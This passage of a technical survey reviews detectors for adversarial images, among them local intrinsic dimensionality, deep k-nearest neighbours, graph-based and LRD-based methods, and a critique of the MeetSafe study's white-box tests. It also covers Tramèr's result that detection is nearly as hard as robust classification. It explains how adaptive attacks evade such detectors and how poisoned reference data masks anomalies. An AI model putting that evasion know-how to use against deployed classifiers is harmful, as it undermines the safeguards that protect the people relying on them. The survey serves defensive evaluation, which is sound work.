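| Images | Score | FGSM | BIM-a | BIM-b | JSMA | CW |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Density | 78.1% | 98.1% | 98.6% | 68.8% | 95.2% |
| MNIST | LID | 96.9% | 99.6% | 99.8% | 92.2% | 99.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | Density | 64.9% | 68.4% | 98.7% | 85.8% | 91.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | LID | 82.4% | 82.5% | 99.8% | 95.9% | 98.9% |
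| SVHN | Density | 70.4% | 77.2% | 99.6% | 86.5% | 87.4% |
| SVHN | LID | 97.6% | 87.6% | 99.7% | 95.1% | 97.6% |

LID did better than density in every column, and it improved most where density was weak. Density was already nearly perfect against BIM-b, which moves images furthest past the boundary.

A defender rarely knows which attack to expect, so Ma and colleagues also trained the CIFAR-10 detectors on FGSM alone and tested them on the other attacks. The AUROC for LID was 82.3% on BIM-a, 91.6% on BIM-b, 89.9% on JSMA and 93.3% on CW. They took this as a sign that different attacks lead to regions with similar dimensional properties. However, LID's lead over density on CW shrank from 7.6 percentage points with training on CW to 2.1 with training on FGSM, because LID's AUROC fell while density's barely changed. Part of LID's advantage therefore came from training on the attack used in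 the test.

### Neighbours' labels, without any known attacks

A detector that needs only normal data avoids this problem. Kernel density can be used this way if the user sets the threshold from normal images, although Feinman and colleagues trained their combined detector on attacked images too. *Deep k-Nearest Neighbors* (Papernot and McDaniel, 2018) proposed another such method, DkNN, which checks whether an image's neighbours share the label the network predicts for it.

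At each layer, DkNN finds the 75 training images whose features are most similar to those of the new image. For each possible class, it counts the neighbours across all layers that have a different label. It does the same for a few hundred normal images held back for calibration, using only each image's true class. The support for a class is the share of calibration images whose count is at least as high as the new image's count for that class. DkNN predicts the class with the most support, and that support is the prediction's credibility.

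Suppose a network has four layers, so that an image has 300 neighbours in all, and 90 of them disagree with the best-supported class. If only 30 of 750 calibration images have 90 or more disagreeing neighbours, the credibility is 4%, and a user would have good reason to reject the prediction.

The labels of an image's neighbours can reveal an attack that density misses. An attack may place an image in a dense part of the wrong class at the last layer, where its density looks normal. In the early layers, the image may still lie among images of its true class. Papernot and McDaniel found that in these layers, adversarial images had neighbours with a wider mix of labels than normal images did.

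DkNN can sometimes find the right answer from these early neighbours. On CW images of house numbers, the ordinary network was right 4.7% of the time and DkNN 80.5%. On BIM images, DkNN was right only 17.9% of the time, probably because more of the neighbours came from the wrong class. Most of DkNN's wrong answers had low credibility, so a user could have rejected many of them.

Papernot and McDaniel didn't report an AUROC for detection. Later researchers turned DkNN's support values into a detector by training a classifier on attacked images, so the method loses the advantage of needing only normal data. Their results range from excellent to barely better than guessing.

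### Detectors trained on known attacks

Cohen, Sapiro and Giryes (2019), in *Detecting Adversarial Samples Using Influence Functions and Nearest Neighbors*, asked whether the training images closest to an input are also the ones that most support the network's prediction. They measured support with an influence function,

I(z, x) = −∇L(x)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z),

which estimates how the network's loss on the input x would change if the training image z had slightly more weight in training. Here ∇L is the gradient of the loss with respect to the network's parameters, and H is the matrix of second derivatives. A negative value means that z is helpful, because more weight on it would reduce the loss.

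The detector finds the most helpful and most harmful training images, then records how far each lies from x in feature space and where it ranks among x's neighbours. The helpful images tend to be close neighbours of a normal image but further from an adversarial one, even if the density around it is normal. A logistic regression trained on attacked images then classifies x as normal or adversarial.

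On CIFAR-100, this gave an AUROC of 96.5% against CW, compared with 93.8% for DkNN and 67.8% for LID. Most of the performance came from the distances to the helpful images, which in a test on CIFAR-10 gave 99.79% alone and 99.82% with the other measurements. The method is slow, since each new image requires an influence calculation over the training set. Cohen and colleagues used a random 10,000 of their 49,000 training images for this step when testing.

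Abusnaina, Wu and colleagues, in *Adversarial Example Detection Using Latent Neighborhood Graph*, also used the relations among the neighbours. Their detector collects an image's nearest neighbours and the neighbours of those neighbours, and links them into a graph according to their distances from one another. A graph neural network then classifies the graph. Two images can have equally distant neighbours, and so the same density, even if one image's neighbours form a single group and the other's form two.

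The reference set also contains attacked copies of normal images, so the detector can detect when an input lies among known attacks. Adding these copies raised the AUROC on CIFAR-10 from 85.6% to 91.4% against PGD, a version of BIM that starts from a random point. The full method had an AUROC of 86.1% against CW on ImageNet, compared with 68.8% for DkNN and 58.8% for LID.

Mao and colleagues trained a small transformer on the distances, labels and order of an image's nearest neighbours instead of choosing a formula in advance. For CW attacks on one CIFAR-10 network, the transformer achieved an AUROC of 82.9%, compared with 72.6% for LID.

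Lorenz, Keuper and Keuper (2022), in *Unfolding Local Growth Rate Estimates for (Almost) Perfect Adversarial Detection*, kept Ma and colleagues' distances but left out the averaging. The LID formula averages ln(s_k / s_i) over the neighbours, where s_i is the distance to the i-th neighbour, and averaging can hide differences between points. A point with neighbours at distances 2.2, 2.2 and 4 has almost the same LID, about 2.5, as one with neighbours at 1.2, 4 and 4, although only the second has a very close neighbour. Their multiLID method keeps all k logarithms at every layer, which gives 260 numbers for 13 layers and k = 20, and passes them to a random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees.

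This method achieved an AUROC of 100% on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet for all six attacks tested. But Lorenz and colleagues trained and tested on the same attack with the same settings, and they write that they "do not claim to have solved the actual problem". Their test sets were also small. A detector with an error rate of almost 1% could still make no errors on 400 images.

### How well the results hold up

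Several of these studies also tested LID against CW, again after training on the same attack. The AUROCs vary widely:

| Study | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ma and colleagues | 98.9% | – | – |
| Cohen and colleagues | 97.8% | 67.8% | – |
| Lorenz and colleagues (wide ResNet) | 91.2% | 56.3% | 62.0% |
| Mao and colleagues (ResNet) | 88.8% | 75.6% | 72.3% |
| Abusnaina and colleagues | 55.6% | – | 58.8% |

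LID did much worse on CIFAR-100 than on CIFAR-10 in all three studies that tried both. The small batches are probably part of the reason. A batch of 100 images has on average one image from each of CIFAR-100's classes, and any given class is missing from more than a third of batches. A normal image therefore often has no close neighbour in the batch, which is enough to make its LID high.

Detection also depends on the size of the change. In Lorenz and colleagues' ImageNet tests, LID had an AUROC of 100% against PGD, which could change each pixel by up to a fixed amount. Its AUROC was only 62.0% against CW, which makes the smallest change it can, and 60.3% against DeepFool, which moves an image just across the nearest class boundary. This pattern fits the explanation that the boundary lies close to the data.

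Abusnaina and colleagues chose the smallest changes that still fooled the classifier more than half the time, which may explain their low scores for LID on CIFAR-10. DkNN also scored low in their CIFAR-10 tests, with AUROCs of 51% to 70%, whereas Cohen and colleagues had found 85% to 97%. Any failed attacks left in the test would also have lowered DkNN's scores, because the neighbours of a correctly classified image mostly agree with the prediction.

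Unfamiliar attacks are a more serious problem for detectors trained on known ones. Abusnaina and colleagues' graph detector had an AUROC of 91.4% against PGD on CIFAR-10 when trained on PGD, but 63.1% when trained on CW. Mao and colleagues trained LID on BIM attacks against one network and tested it on CW attacks against another. LID's AUROC was 50.2%, about the same as guessing, and their own method reached only 58.8%.

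LID failed most strikingly in Lorenz and colleagues' transfer tests. A LID detector trained on DeepFool had an AUROC of 0.3% against PGD on ImageNet, so it ranked almost every PGD image as more normal than the normal images. The same kind of detector had an AUROC of 100% when trained on PGD. LID therefore differed between normal and PGD images, but the pattern that identified DeepFool ranked them in the wrong order. At least on ImageNet, this is hard to reconcile with the idea that all attacks lead to regions with similar dimensional properties. Random forests transferred better on average, though not between every pair of attacks.

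DkNN's support values were less sensitive to the choice of training attack. When Cohen and colleagues trained the final classifier on FGSM instead of CW, its AUROC against CW on CIFAR-10 fell only from 96.9% to 96.8%. On CIFAR-100, AUROC dropped more for some attacks, including from 76.7% to 62.4% for DeepFool.

### Work from 2025 and 2026

Recent work gives little support to the older results. Huang and colleagues also found LID alone unreliable in tests on the related problem of poisoned training data. MeetSafe, a newer adversarial detector, uses local reachability density instead of LID.

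In *A Unified Detection Framework for AI-Related Content and Artifacts*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) use Mahalanobis distance to detect both adversarial images and machine-written text. They introduce a way to estimate the centre and spread of each class when some of the reference data are bad. One version searches for the subset of reference points with the smallest overall spread and ignores the rest. Neighbour methods are also vulnerable to bad reference data, because of masking.

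In *GraphRectify*, Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026) adapt an existing detector to a new classifier. Detectors that use a classifier's internal features need this because a new network arranges its features differently. Their detector also uses a graph, but each node represents a layer of the network instead of a neighbouring image. They keep the part that analyses the graph and train only the parts that convert the new network's features into its input. Over all their tests, this gave a higher AUROC than training a detector from scratch, although training from scratch remained competitive when there was very little data.

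Changing the classifier also affects neighbour-based detectors. DkNN needs new feature vectors for the training images and a new calibration. The LID detector and the other methods trained on attacks also need new adversarial images made against the new network and a retrained final classifier.

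## Local reachability density as an adversarial detector: the MeetSafe study

MeetSafe is a detector for adversarial images that combines LRD with two older scores, whitening and feature squeezing. It first appeared in a master's thesis, *Leveraging Feature Extraction to Detect Adversarial Examples* (Stenhuis, 2024). *MeetSafe* (Stenhuis, Liu and colleagues, 2025) then presented it as a defence against attackers who know how the detector works.

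The idea of combining scores predates MeetSafe. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) introduced whitening in *Early Methods for Detecting Adversarial Images* and expected attackers to get around it eventually. They suggested using several imperfect detectors together, so that an attacker would have to change the image more conspicuously to evade them all.

### How MeetSafe scores an image

MeetSafe works in six steps:

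1. Pick a random pool of up to 500 hidden units from one layer of the classifier. A hidden unit is one number in that layer's feature vector.
2. Attack the training images with FGSM, the one-step attack, and keep the ten units that shift the most.
3. Divide each unit by its standard deviation, so that no unit dominates the distances.
4. Find a new image's eight nearest neighbours among the normal training images and calculate its LRD. Repeat this for many random subsets of the ten units and combine the results.
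5. Calculate the whitening and feature-squeezing scores.
6. Fit a Gaussian mixture, a sum of several bell curves, to the three scores of normal images. Flag a new image if its scores are less likely under this mixture than those of 90% of normal images.

The size of a unit's shift in step 2 is

U = average of |a(x′) − a(x)| / σ,

where a(x) is the unit's value for a normal image, a(x′) its value for the attacked copy, and σ the unit's standard deviation. If one unit has a standard deviation of 2 and shifts by 3 on average, U is 1.5. If another has a standard deviation of 0.1 and shifts by 0.4, U is 4, so MeetSafe prefers the second unit.

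Using only ten units also saves memory. Stenhuis and colleagues calculated that I-Defender, an earlier detector that fits a Gaussian mixture to a whole layer, would need at least 372 GiB for a ResNet-50.

Step 6 can catch images that no single score would. Suppose the three scores are independent and each follows a bell curve, and an image lies 1.5 standard deviations from the average on all three. About 13% of normal images lie at least that far from the average on a given score, so a cut-off that flags the most extreme 10% would accept the image. But only about 8% of normal images have a combination of scores at least as unlikely as this one, so the same cut-off applied to the combination would flag it.

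### What is new about its LRD

Breunig and colleagues defined LRD in 2000, although the paper's abstract presents it as a new proposal. The paper adds the choice of units, the scaling and the random subsets. The random subsets are the feature bagging of Lazarevic and Kumar.

The paper also describes the reachability distance as "capped" by the neighbour's k-distance, but its formula correctly takes the larger of the k-distance and the actual distance, so the k-distance is a floor. If an attacked image lies at distance 5 from neighbours whose k-distances are 1, the floor leaves the distance at 5, while a cap would reduce it to 1 and make the image look normal.

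In some places the paper calls this component LOF. The published algorithm uses one divided by LRD, without LOF's comparison with the neighbours.

*Attack Agnostic Detection of Adversarial Examples via Random Subspace Analysis* (2020) projects an image's features onto many random subspaces and checks whether the image resembles the same class in each, as a normal image should but an adversarial one may not. MeetSafe also uses random subsets of the feature information, but it combines them into one density score, which could hide disagreement between them.

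### Whitening and feature squeezing

Natural images vary a lot in some directions of pixel space, such as overall brightness, and hardly at all in others. Whitening finds these directions and, much like Mahalanobis distance, divides an image's coefficient in each one by its standard deviation across normal images. A tiny change in a direction that hardly varies then stands out.

Hendrycks and Gimpel used the variance of the coefficients in the least variable directions as their score. On CIFAR-10, this score had an AUROC of 100% against FGSM and 92.8% against an attack with many small steps. They tried to create adversarial images with a normal variance and failed for 92% of the CIFAR-10 images they started from. However, *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) reports that attackers have since circumvented Hendrycks and Gimpel's methods.

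Unlike the original method, MeetSafe selects the directions that FGSM disturbs most, and its published algorithm doesn't show the division by the standard deviation. Results for the original method may therefore not carry over to MeetSafe.

Feature squeezing compares the classifier's output for an image with its output for a simplified copy. In *Feature Squeezing*, Xu, Evans and Qi (2017) simplified images by reducing the number of colour levels or smoothing neighbouring pixels. The score is the sum of the absolute differences between the two lists of class probabilities, and ranges from 0 to 2. If the classifier gives 90% to "truck" and 10% to "cat" for the original, but 10% and 90% for the copy, the score is 0.8 + 0.8 = 1.6. When several kinds of simplification are used, the final score is the largest of their scores.

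This works best when the simplification undoes the attack. If only black and white are allowed, a dark pixel that an attacker raises from 0.1 to 0.4 still becomes 0. Xu and colleagues detected 98% of successful attacks on MNIST and 85% on CIFAR-10, with false-alarm rates of 4% and 5%. On CIFAR-10, they detected every image from the version of CW that minimizes straight-line distance, but only 21% of FGSM images, probably because FGSM's larger changes remain after the simplification. Whitening works well against FGSM, so the two scores should complement each other.

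### LRD on its own

Stenhuis and colleagues tested LRD alone before combining it with the other scores. The attacks could move an image by a straight-line distance of at most 5. At that limit, FGSM changes each of the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image by 0.09. Each network was trained normally, adversarially (with half the training images attacked), or with reverse cross-entropy, which encourages equal probabilities for all the wrong classes.

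Their measure is accuracy over equal numbers of normal and attacked images, with a false-alarm rate of about 10%. A detector that flagged a random 10% of images would score 50%. An accuracy of 85.2% means the detector catches about 80% of attacks, while 51.6% means it catches about 13%, only slightly more than the share of normal images it flags.

The table gives accuracies on CIFAR-10 for detectors that use hidden units of a ResNet-50. The kernel density score includes Feinman and colleagues' measure of uncertainty.

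| Attack | Training | LRD | Kernel density | LID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | Ordinary | 68.0% | 54.5% | 50.8% |
| FGSM | Adversarial | 85.2% | 66.3% | 58.6% |
| FGSM | Reverse cross-entropy | 64.4% | 81.8% | 54.5% |
| DeepFool | Adversarial | 51.6% | 59.6% | 51.1% |
| DeepFool | Reverse cross-entropy | 77.5% | 78.5% | 51.3% |
| CW | Adversarial | 52.0% | 56.1% | 50.1% |
| CW | Reverse cross-entropy | 62.1% | 70.7% | 51.3% |

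LRD's best result, 85.2%, was against the attack that MeetSafe used to choose the units. On the same network, it was close to chance against DeepFool and CW, which make smaller changes to the input. Kernel density did better than LRD in five of the seven rows and in four of the five gray-box tests on MNIST. There is therefore little evidence that LRD is a better density score than kernel density, the older method.

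The choice of layer may be part of the problem. These units came from late in the network, but FGSM disturbed the early layers of the adversarially trained network more, though how much more varied a lot between runs. The comparison isn't ideal for the older methods either, because every detector had to use the same ten units, whereas Ma and colleagues designed LID to use whole layers throughout the network.

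### LRD against the local outlier factor

Stenhuis and colleagues also compared LRD with LOF on the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, using 30 random subsets of features. LRD was clearly more accurate, and the choice of k affected it less. They judged k = 8 best for both.

Dropping the ratio may help for several reasons. As with OOD images, an attacked image's neighbours may also be isolated, or the classes may have similar densities, which leaves the ratio little to correct. The ratio also combines two noisy estimates. If chance makes a normal image's LRD 10% too low and its neighbours' average LRD 10% too high, its LOF is 1.1 / 0.9 = 1.22 instead of 1. The study doesn't test whether LOF does better where classes differ widely in density.

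Comparing LRD with the plain average distance to the neighbours or with the k-distance would have been more useful, but Stenhuis and colleagues tested neither distance. Apart from its smoothing, LRD should rank images much as the average distance does, and without these comparisons it is unclear whether the smoothing improves detection.

LOF can work well on other data. *DODEM* (2023) used it to find adversarial inputs among industrial sensor readings, and compared it with a one-class SVM, which draws a boundary around the normal data. LOF averaged an F2 score of 89%, and the one-class SVM reached at most 63%. F2 combines the share of attacks detected with the share of alarms that are real, and gives more weight to detection. Both scores are optimistic because they use the best setting for each test.

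On one of the datasets, LOF's F2 rose from 78% when 1% of the inputs were adversarial to 98% when 20% were. Part of such a rise is expected even if the detector's error rates stay the same, because more of its alarms are real when attacks are common. For example, a detector that catches 90% of attacks and flags 1% of normal inputs has an F2 of 76% when 1% of the inputs are adversarial and 91% when 20% are.

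### Results for the whole system

The next table shows MeetSafe's accuracy with eight bell curves in the mixture. STL-10 is a set of larger photographs, 96 by 96 pixels, in ten classes. The networks were ResNet-50s, except in the CIFAR-10 column marked VGG-13.

| Test | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10, VGG-13 | MNIST | STL-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, adversarial training | 82.9% | 94.2% | 89.7% | 48.5% |
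| DeepFool, adversarial training | 75.2% | 68.6% | 94.1% | 66.5% |
| CW, adversarial training | 80.4% | 80.3% | 95.8% | 51.7% |
| CW, reverse cross-entropy | 81.8% | 68.9% | 95.8% | 57.4% |
| CW, white-box | 74.5% | 89.6% | 98.9% | 54.4% or 61.9% |

MeetSafe is much more consistent than LRD alone. Against CW on the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, for example, it scored 80.4% and LRD scored 52.0%. But MeetSafe did little better than guessing in several of the STL-10 tests.

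The paper gives two white-box figures for STL-10 without explaining the difference. The lower figure is from a table that labels the network as trained with reverse cross-entropy. The higher figure is from a table that uses the best training method for each detector, which was adversarial training for MeetSafe on STL-10. The two figures therefore probably describe different networks.

The classifier's mistakes also limit the scores. An image the classifier already gets wrong stays unaltered in the CW and DeepFool tests but still counts as attacked. The STL-10 networks classified only about 61% of normal images correctly, so even a perfect detector could score only about 81%.

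The larger images in Tiny-ImageNet were also a problem. They are 64 pixels wide and fall into 200 classes. On the network with ordinary training, MeetSafe scored 95.4% against FGSM but 55.3% against CW. Attacks that change colours or add shadows can alter an image substantially without being conspicuous. On CIFAR-10, MeetSafe's accuracy against these attacks ranged from 55.3% to 81.5%.

The paper's abstract gives accuracies of 74% against adaptive attacks, 96% against classic attacks and 79% against white-box attacks. The 74% figure matches the white-box result on CIFAR-10. The 96% figure is close to the best gray-box results, such as 95.8% on MNIST, and is far from typical. The 79% figure is probably an average over datasets, since Stenhuis's thesis reports 62% on STL-10, 75% on CIFAR-10 and 99% on MNIST, which average 78.7%. The paper's introduction adds a plus sign to all three figures,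 as if they were minimums, but the STL-10 results are well below them.

The abstract also describes MeetSafe as at least 2.3 times faster than comparison methods. The paper's only timing comparison is with the ResNet-50 classifier, and the factor there is about 2.3. MeetSafe runs the classifier on the original image and on two simplified copies, so it is most likely about 2.3 times slower than the classifier alone.

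### How much each score contributes

To measure the contribution of each score, Stenhuis and colleagues removed one at a time from MeetSafe on the CIFAR-10 network trained with reverse cross-entropy. The changes in accuracy are in percentage points:

| Score removed | CW | DeepFool | FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRD | −5.4 | −11.7 | +2.7 |
| Whitening | −19.1 | −14.5 | −23.4 |
| Feature squeezing | −19.7 | −13.7 | +4.8 |

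LRD helped most clearly against DeepFool and contributed the least against CW. MeetSafe detected FGSM slightly better without LRD, which is surprising because FGSM is the attack used to choose LRD's units. The white-box accuracy on this network had a 95% confidence interval of ±4 points over five runs. If the other tests vary as much, the 5.4-point loss on CW could be partly noise, and the gain on FGSM could be entirely noise.

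### What the white-box test measures

For the white-box test, Stenhuis and colleagues made CW keep MeetSafe's anomaly score low as well as fool the classifier, by adding a penalty to its objective:

c* × max(0, s/τ − 1 + 0.05).

Here s is the anomaly score, τ is the threshold and c* sets the weight of the penalty. The penalty disappears once s is more than 5% below τ, so if τ is 10, the attack must bring s below 9.5 to avoid it.

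The defender succeeds if MeetSafe flags an attacked image or the classifier labels it correctly. This is a reasonable way to score a complete defence, because an attack does no harm if the classifier still gets the image right. But it means the 74.5% on CIFAR-10 isn't a detection rate. With 10% false alarms, it implies that about 59% of the attacked images were either flagged or classified correctly, and the other 41% were misclassified without being flagged.

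A weak attack makes the detector look good. The white-box accuracy was higher than the gray-box accuracy on MNIST (98.9% against 95.8%) and on the VGG-13 network (89.6% against at most 80.3%). Knowing about the detector can't hurt an attacker, who could always ignore that knowledge and use the ordinary attack. The search for a change that satisfies both requirements must therefore have failed on many images where a simpler attack would have succeeded.

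Under white-box attack, LRD on its own scored 51.6% on CIFAR-10 and 50.7% on STL-10 when it used hidden units, about the same as guessing. With BRISQUE features, which summarize how natural an image's pixel contrasts look, it scored 80.6% on STL-10, far higher than MeetSafe. But a detector that never raised an alarm would have scored almost the same if every attack had failed, because the average of 100% on attacked images and the classifier's 61% accuracy on normal images is about 81%. Stenhuis and colleagues don't count this version as robust, because BRISQUE includes steps that are not smooth, and the attack needs smooth functions to guide its search.

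The same concern applies to MeetSafe as a whole. Reducing the number of colour levels rounds each pixel, and a tiny change to a pixel usually leaves the rounded value the same, so the attack gets no information about which way to change the pixel. Stenhuis and colleagues don't describe any substitute for this step that would provide that information.

Whitening alone scored 79.2% in the white-box test on CIFAR-10, higher than the full MeetSafe combination. This surprised the MeetSafe researchers, because Carlini and Wagner had shown in 2017 that whitening is not robust. MeetSafe's version may be harder to evade than the original, but it seems at least as likely that the attack was weaker. Whitening did badly on the other datasets, with 59.9% on MNIST and 45.6% on STL-10, so the combination still works on more kinds of image.

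The false-alarm rate would be a problem in practice even if the white-box figures held up. A service that receives 100,000 normal images a day would get about 10,000 false alarms. *Adversarial Example Detection for DNN Models* compared detectors at rates between 1% and 10%, which puts MeetSafe at the top of the range. Xu and colleagues aimed for less than 5%, because most real inputs are harmless and a detector with many false alarms "would be useless for many security-sensitive tasks".

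### Replications and related work

There seems to be no independent replication of MeetSafe. The thesis and the paper report largely the same experiments, so their agreement adds little.

*Provable Adversarial Detection* (2026) also supports the general idea of combining different kinds of evidence. It combines local and global comparisons of an image's features. Either kind alone gave accuracies between 65% and 83%, and together they gave 97% to 98%. Against attackers who targeted the detector, accuracy was 84% to 90% on three collections of small images, including CIFAR-10. That is higher than MeetSafe's 74.5%, but the attacker in MeetSafe's test knows everything, while these attackers did not know a secret string of bits that the detector uses.

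## What detection can promise against an informed attacker

Natural outliers, such as readings from a faulty sensor, are the same whether or not anyone checks them, so a detector that caught 90% of past faults will probably catch about 90% of future faults of the same kind. An attacker may respond to the detector by trying a different change to the input, which would make the past detection rate a poor guide to the next attack.

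Suppose 1,000 slightly altered versions of a photograph fool a classifier, and the detector flags 990 of them. If a fixed attack, designed without regard to the detector, produces one of these versions at random, the detector catches it 99% of the time. An attacker who searches for the other ten can evade detection every time. Tests with fixed attacks therefore measure something like the detector's average performance over altered images, but security depends on its performance on the image it handles worst.

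*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) calls defending against fixed attacks "necessary but not sufficient" and advises assuming that the attacker knows how the defence works, since a method can't reasonably be expected to stay secret. Many density-based and neighbour-based detectors lost most of their detection rate when Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, and later researchers designed attacks using knowledge of how the detectors worked.

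### Tramèr's reduction

Theory also gives reason to doubt that detecting attacks is much easier than resisting them. *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) proved that anyone with a detector robust to changes of size e can build a classifier robust to changes of size e/2, although the classifier may be too slow to run.

"Detector" here means the whole system, a classifier that can also reject an input. It is robust on an image x if it accepts x with the right label and, for every image within distance e of x, either rejects that image or labels it correctly. The new classifier has no option to reject. It handles an incoming image z, which an attacker may have altered, as follows:

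1. Run the detector on z. If it accepts z, return its label.
2. If it rejects z, search for any image within e/2 of z that it accepts, and return the label of that image.
3. If there is no such image, guess.

Suppose the detector is robust on x, meaning that it accepts x and correctly labels every image it accepts within e of x. An attacker then moves x by at most e/2 to get z. If the detector accepts z, its label is right. If it rejects z, the classifier searches for an accepted image within e/2 of z. The search always succeeds because x is such an image. It may find a different image first, but any image within e/2 of z is within e of x, so the classifier still returns the right label.

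For example, suppose images are points on a line, with a cat at 0 and a truck at 4. The detector accepts points from −0.5 to 0.5 as cats and points from 3.5 to 4.5 as trucks, and rejects everything else. It is robust to changes of size 3, because moving either image by up to 3 never takes it into the other's region. The classifier should therefore withstand changes of 1.5. If an attacker moves the cat to 1.5, the detector rejects it, and the classifier searches within 1.5 of that point, from 0 to 3. The only accepted points in that range are cats, so it labels the image a cat. If the attacker moves the cat to 2.2, the search covers 0.7 to 3.7 and finds only trucks. The detector still rejects this point, but the classifier wrongly labels it a truck.

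Tramèr compares the construction to error-correcting codes. If a sender repeats every bit three times, the receiver can detect up to two flipped bits in each group of three but can correct only one.

A similar construction works in the other direction. Given a classifier robust to changes of e/2, we can build a detector that rejects an input whenever some point within e/2 of it gets a different label. If an attacker moves x by e, the point halfway between x and the altered image is within e/2 of both. The classifier is robust at x, so it labels the halfway point correctly. If it labels the altered image incorrectly, the two labels differ and the detector rejects the image. The detector also rejects normal images close to a decision boundary, so it can be less accurate than the classifier on normal images.

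### What "nearly" as hard means

Detection is only "nearly" as hard as classification. A detector can be turned into a classifier, but that classifier handles changes only half as large, and the search it needs may be impossible in practice. Trying just two values for each of the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image would mean checking about 10^925 images.

Tramèr argues that the classifier would be surprising even if it can't be run in practice, because nobody knew how to make classifiers much more robust through computation alone. The construction needs no training data beyond what the detector used, and a shortage of data seems to limit robustness more than a shortage of computing power does. Adversarially trained networks can already classify every attacked CIFAR-10 training image correctly, yet they still fail on many attacked images outside the training set.

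This part of the argument is empirical, and later theory complicates it. *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?* (Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss, 2025) constructs tasks on which a defence that does more computation after seeing the input can withstand attackers that no fixed model trained with the same resources can withstand. The proof shows that computation at the time of use can improve robustness, but it relies on cryptographic assumptions and artificial tasks with many valid answers, so it doesn't show that slow image classifiers would be more robust.

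### What published detectors implicitly claimed

Researchers can use the reduction to check a detection result against results for classifiers, which have been tested more thoroughly. If a detector is robust on 90% of images at a given distance, there is a slow classifier that is robust on at least 90% at half that distance. If the best known classifier is robust on far fewer images at the shorter distance, either the detection result implies a breakthrough in classification or it is wrong.

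Tramèr applied this check to 14 published detectors. Most papers didn't report robustness directly, so he estimated a lower limit by subtracting the rates of flagged normal images, missed attacks and misclassified normal images from 100%. One CIFAR-10 detector flagged 20% of normal images, missed 19% of attacks and misclassified 5% of normal images, so its implied robustness was at least 56%. The best classifier at half the distance had a robustness of 10%.

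The results for 12 of the 14 detectors implied a classifier better than the best one available. The table shows five of the 12, including the LID and kernel density detectors. Distances are straight-line unless marked "per pixel", which means that every pixel value can change by up to that amount on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Detector | Images | Size of change | Robustness implied at half that size | Best classifier at half that size |
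|---|---|---|---|---|
| LID (Ma and colleagues) | MNIST | 4.2 | at least 99% | 72% |
| Kernel density (Feinman and colleagues) | CIFAR-10 | 2.7 | at least 43% | 36% |
| Mahalanobis distance (2018) | CIFAR-10 | 20/255 per pixel | at least 81% | 59% |
| Feature squeezing (Xu and colleagues) | ImageNet | 1.0 | at least 67% | 54% |
| Hendrycks and Gimpel | ImageNet | 10/255 per pixel | at least 76% | 30% |

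The comparison is harsh on papers that claimed only to detect certain attacks, because Tramèr treats results on fixed attacks as if they held for every attack. He names reliance on fixed attacks as a main reason for the implausible figures. Some designers tested against informed attackers, but probably with attacks that were too weak. One MNIST detector had an implied robustness of at least 74% against changes of 8.9, more than the average distance from a digit to the nearest image of a different digit. An attacker allowed changes that large could replace one digit with another.

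Classifiers have improved since then, but not enough to make all of these results plausible. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reports that the most robust CIFAR-10 classifier in a standard public ranking withstands changes of 8/255 per pixel on 75.28% of images. The Mahalanobis detector's results implied at least 81% on a harder test, with changes of 10/255.

Certified defences, whose robustness comes with a mathematical proof, fit the reduction closely. Tramèr cites a classifier with a proven robustness of 39% on CIFAR-10 for changes of up to 4/255, and a detector with 37% at 8/255. For changes twice as large, the figures were 33% and 32%. So the best proven detectors tolerated changes about twice as large as the best proven classifiers did, which the theorem would lead us to expect.

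### What detection can still do

The reduction applies to a worst-case attacker who can pick any image within a fixed distance of a normal one. It doesn't apply to natural OOD inputs, such as photographs of house numbers, because nobody chooses them to get past the detector. The k-distance can therefore be useful for finding unfamiliar images even if it offers little security.

Many real attackers are also far from the worst case. NIST describes a commercial phishing-page detector that sent uncertain cases to human analysts. Among 4,600 such cases, researchers found 100 adversarial examples made with simple methods like cropping, masking and blurring. This is good evidence that unsophisticated attacks exist and that sending unusual inputs for review can find some of them. It is weaker evidence of how common sophisticated attacks are, because a successful one might never reach the analysts.

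A detector can also make an attack harder, because someone who must fool both the classifier and the detector may need more attempts or a more conspicuous change. But the operator shouldn't rely on secrecy to make it harder, because NIST reports that attackers who can only submit inputs and see the answers often succeed with fewer than 1,000 attempts.

Detection may help more when the defender can adapt the model to the incoming inputs before answering. Tramèr's theorem assumes a fixed model. In *Two Heads are Better than One*, Palumbo, Guo and colleagues (2023) combined rejection with training on the unlabelled test images. They reached a robust accuracy of 73.9% on CIFAR-10 at a perturbation size of 8/255, up from a previous best of 66.6%. They tested the method with attacks adapted to it, but a stronger attack could lower the figure.

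### Contaminated and outdated reference sets

Even against inputs that don't adapt, a neighbour-based detector needs a clean reference set, because anomalies left in it can mask similar new ones. Bershtman and Cohen (2026), in *Adapting prior-data fitted networks for tabular anomaly detection*, tested detectors on 47 tables, first with clean reference data and then with anomalies left in at their natural rate. The AUROC of the average neighbour distance fell from 85.1% to 73.9%, and that of LOF fell from 82.9% to 65.4%. The isolation forest lost only about three percentage points.

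The damage depends on whether the contamination matches the attack. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) describes a different kind of detector that also relies on trusted data, and tests it on images containing a hidden trigger. The AUROC of one version fell from 99.7% to 87.8% when 5% of the trusted images had the same trigger, but stayed at 99.7% when that 5% had a different trigger.

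As with masking in tables, a larger k can help. *Beyond Known Fakes* (2025) reports that a few outliers in the reference set hurt the detection of AI-generated images with k = 1, while k = 10 largely solved the problem. Bershtman and Cohen give less weight to reference points that lie far from their own neighbours. If a point's isolation score is a, they divide every distance to it by e^(−λa), where λ sets the strength of the correction. With λ = 1 and a = 2, a distance of 0.10 becomes 0.74, so a new anomaly beside that point no longer looks normal. This works for isolated anomalies, but a tight group of more than k near-identical frauds would still have low isolation scores.

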